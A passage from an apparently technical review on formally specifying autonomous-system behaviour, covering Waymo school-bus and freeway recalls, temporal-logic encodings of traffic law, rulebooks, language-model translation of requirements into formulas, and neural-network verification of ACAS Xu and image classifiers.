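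Engineers could require the car's own perception and the remote worker to agree before the car moves. This would reduce the chance of a wrong release, at the risk of more unnecessary waiting. It would help less if both relied on the same poor camera view. In December 2025, before the January incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed. In the letter, the regulator also defined the behaviour under investigation to cover passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, as well as passing at any time while the stop arm is out. That is broader than the statute, under which a driver's duty starts only when the bus has stopped and its signal is operating.

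In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. A query is a request for answers and does not establish that the update failed. The update could have worked exactly as described and still made no difference on 12 January, because the false answer was about the signal, not whether the car was in the way.

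Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record at the time of the recall by saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*). The company also says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Human drivers are a poor standard here, because five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car.

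Overall crash statistics are weak evidence about a single rule. The absence of citations is more direct, but it covers a summer holiday and depends on someone recording each violation.

### Closed lanes and an officer out of sight

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but the three later cars still entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix.

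"Do not drive in a closed lane" is as clear as the school-bus rule, and it also depends on a predicate that is hard to judge. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall over construction zones, gives two possible causes. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better perception would correct only the first fault.

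In another incident, which involved no cones, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Californian police sometimes create these roadblocks to hold traffic back, by having a patrol car with its lights on weave slowly across all the lanes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers being confused by his first roadblock but staying behind the police car out of common sense. He argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people make up temporary rules and signal them to one another. An engineer can write a formula for rolling roadblocks once somebody has thought of them, but the next improvised arrangement will need another formula.

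The second recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

Temporal logic makes the difficulty with hidden officers easy to see. Consider two ways of writing the rule:

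G (stop sign shown → halted)

G (stop sign shown → (halted W waved on))

Here "stop sign shown" means the officer is holding up a hand. Under the first formula, the duty ends when a lorry passes in front of the officer and the car can no longer detect the hand. Under the second, the order stays in force until the officer gives a new one. Most people would understand "stop" in the second sense without being told. But the second formula doesn't cover an officer who walks away without waving, so the car would stay stopped.

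### Six kinds of loss

Some legal rules are already almost formal specifications. The Texas code, for example, requires a driver to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn. When making a rule precise does lose information, the loss is usually one of the kinds in the table.

| Kind of loss | Example | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | At a yield sign, slow to a speed that is "reasonable" in the conditions | A speed for each set of conditions |
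| Missing thresholds | Do not enter a road too flooded to cross | A depth, and how sure the car must be of it |
| Unstated exceptions | An open lane may be used | A police car holding back all traffic |
| Timing | Obey the officer | How long an order lasts when the officer is hidden |
| Hidden assumptions | Stop when the bus's lights are flashing | What to do in fog that hides them |
| Conflicts between rules | Stay stopped for the bus, and make way for an ambulance | Which rule gives way |

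The flooding example comes from a May 2026 recall. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a "potentially untraversable" flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). "Potentially" is hard to make precise because a car that stopped for every possible flood would stop for puddles. Someone has to choose how likely and how deep the flood must be before the car stops.

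The conflict in the last row arises between two rules in the Texas code. When an ambulance approaches with its siren and lights on, a driver must immediately pull over as close as possible to the right-hand edge of the road and stop. If a car has halted in the left lane for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind it, the ambulance rule requires the car to move, but the second school-bus formula forbids any movement. A human driver would probably edge over to the kerb without passing the bus. The statute arguably allows this, because "may not proceed" can mean "may not go past the bus". The formula excludes it only because its author made the seemingly harmless choice to translate "may not proceed" as "stay halted".

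### Restricted English

One remedy is to restrict how people write requirements. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce introduced the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) in 2009, after working on airworthiness rules for jet-engine controls. EARS gives the writer a few sentence patterns built around keywords. "While" introduces a state, "when" an event, and "if … then" an unwanted situation. The main school-bus duty could read: "While a school bus ahead is displaying its stop signal, when the car has halted, the driving system shall keep the car stationary."

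The EARS pattern makes the writer name a condition, a system and a response, so a reviewer can see at once that this sentence gives the car no way to leave. But EARS requirements are still written in English, so the writer can use "displaying its stop signal" without specifying whether that means the lights, the arm or both.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) goes further and translates restricted English into temporal logic. A requirement has fields for its scope, condition, component, timing and response, as in "When bus_signal the car shall within 5 seconds satisfy halted". FRET produces the formula along with an explanation and a diagram of when the requirement applies, so the writer can check whether the formula matches what they meant.

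Informal rules often omit a deadline, and if the writer leaves FRET's timing field empty, FRET interprets the requirement as "eventually". The word "when" can also mislead, because in FRET it refers to the moment a condition becomes true. Suppose two buses stand one behind the other with their signals on. If *bus_signal* means "some bus ahead is signalling", it is already true when the car reaches the second bus, so the requirement is not triggered again. FRET can show the writer this behaviour, but the writer still has to think of the second bus. FRET also treats *bus_signal* as given, so somebody else has to work out how to compute it from camera images.

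### Published formalisations of traffic law

Developers can inspect and reuse the formal versions of German traffic rules published by Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, instead of each translating the traffic code from scratch. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer and colleagues formalized motorway rules, including those on following distance, speed limits, unnecessary braking, emergency lanes and merging traffic, and tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

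The group used the German road traffic regulations and an international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. It also included court decisions, because judges have had to settle details that legislators left open. German law, for example, forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason when someone is following. A formula needs a number for "hard" and a list of reasons that count as compelling.

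The rule on following distance also needs an exception for when another car cuts in and leaves too short a gap through no fault of the driver behind. The formula therefore gives that driver a set time to restore the gap. Without this allowance, drivers could obey the rule only by preventing anyone from cutting in.

Recordings of real traffic are a useful test of such formulas. If many recorded drivers violate the distance rule, they may be breaking the law, or the formula may be stricter than the law as courts apply it. Someone with legal knowledge has to examine the cases to tell which. Applying the formula in a car on the road is also harder than testing it on recordings, because the car must estimate the positions and speeds of vehicles that the recordings already contain.

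Rizaldi, Althoff and colleagues (2017) first wrote Germany's legal rules for overtaking with abstract predicates such as "keeps a safe distance", then defined each predicate in terms of position, speed and acceleration. They used Isabelle, a theorem prover, to check the mathematics and generate a monitoring program from it. This rules out many errors in turning the formulas into code, but it does not establish that a German judge would agree with the definitions.

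### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules can still conflict even when each one has been translated perfectly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposes rulebooks to handle these conflicts. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible trajectory of the car a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. The rules also have an order of priority. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that B violates more than A does.

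Take the car caught between the school bus and the ambulance, and suppose its rulebook has three rules, listed from highest to lowest priority:

1. Do not reach the bus while its signal is on.
2. Make way for an ambulance.
3. Stay stationary while the bus's signal is on.

| Option | Reaches the bus | Blocks the ambulance | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | No | Yes | No |
| Edge over to the kerb | No | No | Yes |
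| Drive past the bus | Yes | No | Yes |

The rulebook selects the kerb because that option violates only the lowest-ranked rule. A single school-bus rule could not have produced this answer. The engineer had to separate "do not pass" from "do not move" and rank the ambulance rule between them.

Unlike penalties, rankings prevent any amount of saved time from outweighing a violation of a higher rule. However, only the top rules remain close to hard constraints, and if every option violates the top rule, the car takes the one that violates it least. Developers may also leave two rules unranked, for instance because countries disagree about them. The rulebook may then not determine which of two trajectories is better, and the choice has to be made another way.

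The December 2025 recall changed a ranking of this kind, however Waymo's software implements it. With "stay stopped for the bus" ranked first, a car that wrongly detects that it is blocking a priority vehicle still stays stopped, so the error does no harm. But misreading the bus's signal switches off the top rule itself, and no order of priorities can correct that.

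## Translation by language models and the check against what was meant

Rulebooks, FRET and temporal logic all require writing in an unfamiliar notation, which the people who know how a product should behave often cannot do. A language model can translate an engineer's plain-English requirement into a formula within seconds, but someone still has to check whether the formula matches what the engineer meant.

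### From a sentence to a formula

A language model produces a formula one symbol at a time, and each symbol depends on the requirement and on the symbols before it. Take an example from Ye and colleagues: within half an hour, an aircraft must be above 10,000 ft and flying at 200 knots or more. The formula needs standard units:

- Half an hour is 30 × 60 = 1,800 s.
- 10,000 ft is 10,000 × 0.3048 = 3,048 m.
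- 200 knots is 200 × 1,852 / 3,600 = 102.89 m/s.

The result is:

F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

The model also has to translate "within" as "eventually" and put both conditions inside that operator. A mistake in any of these steps still produces a well-formed formula, but with a different meaning. Because of rounding, an aircraft flying at exactly 200 knots violates this formula by about a millimetre per second.

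The simplest design is direct prompting, where the model receives an instruction, a few worked examples and the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested it on 15 requirements from seven software documents. They ran six models five times on each requirement and judged all 450 resulting LTL formulas by hand. About three-quarters were correct. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83%, and GPT 5-mini worst, with 63%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the kinds of error are more informative than these success rates.

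Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only two syntax errors, the kind a parser would catch. Far more often the model had omitted part of the requirement (32 cases) or defined a predicate badly (29). In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system broke the requirement. One requirement, for instance, allowed manual override except under two special conditions, *e* and *h*. Only 17% of attempts got it right. A typical wrong answer was:

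G (a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h → X p)

Here *a* means that automatic mode is active, *p* means that override is permitted, and X means "at the next step". The formula requires the system to permit override when neither special condition applies, but it does not forbid override when one does, so a system that always permits override satisfies it.

Repeated attempts help. Four of the six models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of the requirements. But someone then has to pick out a correct formula, which takes much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

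### Dividing up the work

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, used 112 requirements for spacecraft control to examine where direct prompting fails. GPT-4o, an older model, identified 98.5% of the basic statements that belonged in the formulas, but only 49 of its 112 formulas were correct. Most of the errors came from combining the statements.

REQ2LTL therefore makes the model build a tree first. The model identifies the overall scope, such as "in valid mode", and then splits the rest at each "if", "and" or "until" until only simple statements remain. Fixed rules convert the tree into a formula, so the syntax is always valid. Engineers can inspect the tree as a diagram. This method raised accuracy from 44% to 88%. The improvement depended on splitting the requirement gradually. When the model had to produce the whole tree at once, accuracy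 was 59%, lower than the 65% it reached with no tree.

Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. Braking requirements usually have such deadlines. Ye and colleagues' system, ReasonSTL, handles deadlines and units by giving the model tools. In the aircraft example, the model calls one small program to convert the half-hour into seconds and another to convert feet and knots, then inserts the results into the formula. The model still has to choose the right tool and operator.

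Ambiguous sentences are a different problem, because no calculation can settle them. Consider "Whenever the camera and the radar do not work, the car eventually stops." It has two readings:

- G (¬(camera ∧ radar) → F stopped): the car stops if either sensor fails.
- G (¬camera ∧ ¬radar → F stopped): the car stops only if both fail.

*nl2spec* (2023) lets the user decide whether the formula matches what was meant. It pairs each phrase of the sentence with a piece of the formula, and the user can edit, add or delete these sub-translations without rewriting the whole formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its results on 36 difficult sentences, where users' corrections raised accuracy from 44% to 86% with one model and from 33% to 58% with another. The drawback is that users have to understand fragments of temporal logic.

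LTLGuard is meant for small models that a company can run on its own computers. It restricts the model's output to valid grammar, supplies similar translated examples from a library, and returns any parser errors to the model to fix. Valid syntax is weak evidence of a correct translation, because with one 7-billion-parameter model these aids raised the share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7% to 39%.

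The library also influences how the model resolves ambiguity. Andresel and colleagues tested a sentence with the same structure as the camera-and-radar one and found that changing the stored example changed which reading the model produced. A company could use this to apply its own conventions consistently, but an engineer who never sees the stored example will not know that it determined the reading.

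### What the scores measure

Most benchmarks compare the model's formula with a reference formula. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark of 28,880 pairs, each matching a formula with a requirement, and the requirements are in English and Chinese. They generated the formulas from templates and had a language model write a matching requirement for each. Real projects start from the requirement, so they also had people write roughly 200 requirements without the templates.

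| System | Matches the reference (English) | Judged correct by people (English) | Matches the reference (handwritten set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

The automatic comparison can reject a correct formula over a harmless difference, such as a different predicate name. When people judged the meaning of 100 sampled translations instead, ReasonSTL lost its large lead and only matched much larger commercial models. Its advantage is that it has only 4 billion parameters and runs locally, so a manufacturer need not send confidential requirements to another company. All three systems still mistranslated nearly half of the requirements.

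A reference formula is also only one reading of the requirement. One of the spacecraft requirements states that, in a certain mode, the output "will be set" to one of four navigation computations. GPT-4o's formula required this immediately, while the annotators' formula required it only eventually, so a system that took an hour would comply. GPT-4o's answer counted as an error, although an engineer might well prefer it.

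In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four public benchmarks and found incorrect references, trivial formulas and ambiguous sentences with only one accepted reading. In one benchmark, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. The benchmarks are also easier than real rules. Items in one of them average 9 words, compared with 273 for the sections of Virginia's driving code they studied. When the researchers translated both with four model configurations, the four resulting formulas all had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark items but only 25% of the legal sections.

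Newcomb and Ochoa avoided some of these problems by using their reference formulas only as guides and judging each translation against the requirement's text. But this still measures only agreement with the written requirement, so if the engineer forgot a condition, a perfect translation will omit it too.

### Putting the formula back into English

Ye and Yin try to catch both bad translations and incomplete requirements. After a model produces an STL formula, a separate component describes it in English, and the user accepts or corrects the description. In one example, the user wanted a projector's blackout blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula was F[0,300] closed, which the system described as the blind being closed "at some point" in the next 300 seconds. The user objected, and the second attempt was G[0,300] closed. The component that writes the description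 is given only the formula, because if it were also given the requirement, it might repeat the requirement and hide the mistake.

On 500 requirements written by experts, the loop raised the two best models' scores from about 89% to 99.2%. The higher figure counts formulas that an automated judge accepted, which may include incorrect ones, but experts who examined 634 accepted formulas found only five wrong.

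Much of the loop's advantage also comes from the design of the benchmark. Ye and Yin included 43 requirements, or 8.6% of the benchmark, that lacked necessary information such as a threshold. A model that translates only once can only guess the missing value. The loop could get it from a simulated user who had an expert's corrected requirement, but a real engineer may not have the answer ready.

Ye and Yin also tested the loop with people, in 280 sessions that covered 40 requirements and seven models. With the four strongest models, participants accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. This figure also counts acceptances, which may include incorrect formulas. In another experiment, Ye and Yin made the automated judge accept incorrect formulas 10% of the time. With one mid-sized model, the loop then reached acceptance for 92% of requirements, but the share of correct formulas fell from 76%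 to 62.5%.

### A confidence guarantee for translations

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translation method designed to reach a success rate that the user chooses, such as 99%. The method builds an LTL formula for a robot command piece by piece, sampling a language model several times for each piece. Suppose that in ten samples the next operator is "eventually" seven times, "always" twice and "until" once. The method keeps every answer whose frequency exceeds a cut-off, set using commands with known correct translations. With a cut-off of 15%, "eventually" and "always" remain. The method repeats this with a second model and keeps only the answers that remain for both. If more than one is left, the user chooses. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

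Conformal prediction, the statistical technique, guarantees the chosen rate only for commands from the same distribution as those used to set the cut-off. A cut-off set using commands to fetch boxes gives no guarantee for traffic laws, although Sundarsingh and colleagues report good results on some unfamiliar commands. The guarantee also holds only on average across commands. If a product has 100 requirements and each translation independently has a 99% chance of being correct, there is a 63% chance that at least one formula is wrong. A controller proved to satisfy the wrong formula could break the intended rule on every drive.

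### Contradictory, trivial and impossible requirements

Programs can detect some faulty specifications without information about what the engineer wanted. LTLGuard, for example, runs a satisfiability check on its translations and reports which requirements contradict each other. Andresel and colleagues tested it on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The checker correctly found a contradiction.

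They then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted". The model translated this as "no request is ever made", which contradicts the third requirement instead. A contradiction can therefore come from the translation as well as from the requirements. With two other wordings, one version of the system joined the three formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removed the contradiction.

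A formula can also be trivial, meaning that every possible run satisfies it and it constrains nothing. G (gap > 12 → gap > 10) is an example. A checker finds such formulas by testing whether any run satisfies the negation. If none does, the formula is trivial. One of the formulas that Saha and colleagues generated from Virginia's driving code was trivial.

More often, a rule is meaningful but never applies to the system under test. The school-bus rule has the form G (duty → …), and if a faulty definition keeps *duty* false, every run satisfies the rule. Engineers can detect this by checking whether the system also satisfies G ¬duty. If it does, passing the original rule is no evidence that the car behaves well near buses.

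Other requirements are consistent and have content, but no controller could meet them. Suppose a car must brake if and only if a pedestrian will step into the road within the next second:

G (brake ↔ F[0,1] steps_out)

A satisfiability checker accepts this formula because some recorded drives could satisfy it by luck. But the car has to act before it can know what the pedestrian will do. A realisability check detects this problem by using a game much like the one used to compute a shield. The requirement is realisable if the controller has a strategy that always succeeds without knowing the future. Newcomb and Ochoa note that FRET passes some of its formulas to tools that perform this check.

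Adding an assumption about the environment can make an impossible requirement realisable, but it can also make a rule trivial. If an engineer assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, a rule about pedestrians who cross elsewhere never applies.

The first formula for the blackout blind passes all these tests. It contradicts nothing, some runs violate it, and a controller can easily satisfy it. Only a person who knew what the user wanted could tell it was wrong.

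### How well people read formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can make that judgement. They gave 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and STL specifications for the blue team's movements. Each participant judged 30 cases, deciding whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

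Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is the worse kind of error, because the reviewer misses the dangerous case.

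Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Only 13 of the participants in the experiment rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, everyone was new to the task, and nobody lost anything by approving a bad specification. Siu and colleagues therefore do not use the 45% to predict how engineers would perform on a real product. But their formulas were short and the opposing players never moved, so a real specification would be harder to judge.

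Other studies suggest that the result depends on the task. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Greenman and others in which students and researchers who knew LTL made many mistakes translating English into formulas but did well translating formulas into English. Those participants were also better at judging whether a particular run satisfied a formula, though Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias towards approval in that task too. In Ye and Yin's later sessions, people compared two English descriptions, which is easier than predicting everything a formula permits. But an accurate description can still fail to make the reader think of the one permitted run that ends in a collision.

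### Judging examples instead of formulas

Example traces make such consequences visible. A trace is one concrete run of the system, and a person can judge it without reading any logic. Suppose three models translate the aircraft requirement in three ways:

- At some moment in the half-hour, the aircraft meets both conditions.
- It meets each condition at some moment, but not necessarily the same one.
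- It meets both conditions and keeps meeting them for five minutes.

| Flight | Both at one moment | Each at some moment | Both for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions at minute 20, then slows a minute later | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Is above 10,000 ft only at minute 10 and at 200 knots only at minute 25 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the engineer accepts the first flight and rejects the second, only the first translation remains. The engineer doesn't need to know STL to give either answer, and having to choose between alternatives means they can't just approve whatever the system proposes. Siu and colleagues recommend both offering several specifications and showing example runs.

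NeuroStar, the system of Saha and colleagues, automates the search for such traces. It generates several formulas for a text, converts them into automata and computes traces that some formulas allow and others forbid. Language models then judge which of these traces the text allows, and their answers guide the next round of formulas. The researchers tried to check the final formulas for Virginia's driving code directly against the legal text, but this took too long. For each formula, human reviewers instead examined one trace that it classed as a violation. In 89 of 106 cases, most reviewers agreed that the trace broke the law. This check can prove that a formula is wrong, but it cannot show that the formula classes all other traces correctly.

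*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that learns the formula itself from a teacher who labels traces and answers questions in plain language. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers reduce 1,000 candidates to one. The method works only if the intended formula is among the candidates and the teacher labels correctly. The paper leaves a study with human users who make mistakes to future work.

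### Why no proof can settle the matter

Although a proof can show that two formulas are equivalent or that a system satisfies one of them, it cannot show that a formula matches an engineer's intention, because the intention is not a formula. If the engineer writes the intention down formally so that a tool can compare the two, the new formula may also fail to match the intention. Andresel and colleagues accept that nobody can fully evaluate the meaning of a translation, because informal requirements have no authoritative formal version. Ye and Yin add that a better translator cannot recover information that the author never wrote down.

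The argument against proof is sound, and those who favour examples can accept it. Engineers can discover that a formula does not match their intention without a proof, and each counterexample they correct removes an error. The blackout blind and the 634 audited formulas show that this can work well in practice. A specification that has passed hundreds of well-chosen examples deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested, even if neither has been proved to match what was meant.

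Examples help least with situations the engineer never considered. Sometimes the engineer had no intention for such a case and has to decide on the spot what the car should do. Tools that compare formulas are also limited, because they can build traces only from the predicates in those formulas. If no candidate for SMIRK's pedestrian requirement has a predicate for posture, no generated trace will distinguish a person lying on the road from one standing up. Recordings of real traffic could reveal that omission, but only if they include such a case and a reviewer notices it.

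## Specifying what a single neural network must do

Engineers can specify a few neural networks exactly because their inputs are physical quantities. The best-known examples belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

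Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the network's own aircraft, and the speed of each aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, and strong right turn. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time left until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs.

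### A property that a verifier can decide

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of head-on.
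- The network's own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more.
- The intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more.

In that case, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. A pilot can read and dispute this property because every term in it is a distance, an angle or a speed.

To check the property, a verifier searches for a violation, meaning an input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ranges. This is hard because the network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit has two cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

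A network with two units shows how a verifier can prove a property without trying every input. Let a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and let the output be a + b. The property is that the output is at most 2 for every x from −2 to 2. Each unit can reach 2, so adding their separate bounds gives a maximum of 4, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 2. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for the whole range.

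Reluplex postponed such splits. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, by letting a unit have the wrong output during the search. It split a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the property covers in just under eight hours, with splits nested about 22 deep on average.

Two other violations led to different responses. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. People who knew the system could tell that the specification was wrong. In the other case, a network departed from the original table on a particular input and needed retraining.

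### What network verifiers can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual competition between verifiers. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47. In 2017, Reluplex ran out of time on five combinations, including the only test of the seventh property.

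The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. It calculates bounds layer by layer on graphics processors and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose, as in the two-unit example. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Verifiers have become much easier to build, but someone still has to supply the property to be verified.

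The tools also make mistakes. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so each of the two must have contradicted α,β-CROWN at least once. Rounding can cause such contradictions, and the rules do not penalise a counterexample that misses the required output by 0.0001 or less. α,β-CROWN also gave one incorrect answer on a set of problems designed to test whether verifiers can be trusted. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program could check.

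### Correct advice that comes too late

The networks satisfy the head-on property, but this does not keep the aircraft apart. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they start 1,800 feet apart, they meet in less than a second. The strongest advice is a turn of 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. In aviation, two aircraft at the same height have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other. A network can therefore satisfy the property in every such encounter without preventing any near mid-air collisions.

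To find out whether the advice comes early enough, someone has to analyse the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the near-collisions:

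1. They divided all the states that count as near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group and each piece of advice, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept the states in which a network would really have given that advice.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or until they reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet away, where the system is not yet active.

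Reaching such a starting point means an ordinary approach can end in a near-collision. The program usually found one in under a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed the result by replaying the encounter on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder coming from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran then narrowed the operating conditions and proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. The proof does not apply to the original networks even at the higher speeds, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, and they suggest that this could help with certification.

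These failures are rare in random encounters. Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, and batches with both aircraft at the same height averaged about 17 near-collisions each. The system's designers had judged it by how much it reduced overall risk, because no advice can save an aircraft from a faster one that pursues it. That reasoning does not excuse the turn back into the intruder's path, because the intruder flew straight and the system itself created the danger.

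### Local robustness

For a network that reads camera images, the inputs are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and no range of brightness values means "a person is ahead". Researchers therefore usually verify local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. For a given image x and a distance δ, every image x′ must satisfy

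‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ → label(x′) = label(x)

The left side means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than δ. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and δ is 2, each may go up or down by up to 2. The property doesn't require anyone to define what the image shows. A verifier can check it in the same way as the head-on property, because each input again has a lower and an upper limit and the conclusion again compares scores.

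The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the competition's image problems, most of which require local robustness.

| Network | What must stay the same | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, with 138 million parameters | The label, when between one and all of the pixels vary | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | At least one box that finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
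| Indoor object classifiers | The label, when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | The label, when each pixel varies by 1 step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | The label, when each pixel varies by 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The proportions are a poor guide to typical networks, because the designers of some sets removed the easy problems. Another set comes from networks trained to be robust, one of which classifies 83.5% of 10,000 small test images correctly. The verifier could prove the correct label for 66.0% when each pixel varies by up to two steps. Widening the guarantee to eight steps lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. A network trained for that distance classifies 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove the correct label for 35.5%.

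Local robustness is not a safety requirement, since a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow is locally robust if it makes the same mistake in every similar image. The competition's problems avoid this by requiring the correct label, which someone must supply for each image. The proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of those images, and a camera on the road will almost never record a picture that close to a test image.

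The neighbourhoods are physically tiny. For the indoor classifiers, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than eight brightness levels.

If no small change to any possible image may alter its label, a network can comply only by giving every image the same label. For example, a picture of a pedestrian can be turned into a picture of an empty road by moving each pixel value at most two steps at a time. This takes at most 128 changes, and if none of them may alter the label, both pictures must get the same one. Katz and colleagues defined a weaker version that limits how much the scores may change between any two similar inputs. A network can satisfy this version and still label images differently, but they could prove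 it only for small networks, because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once.

### No definition of "pedestrian" in pixels

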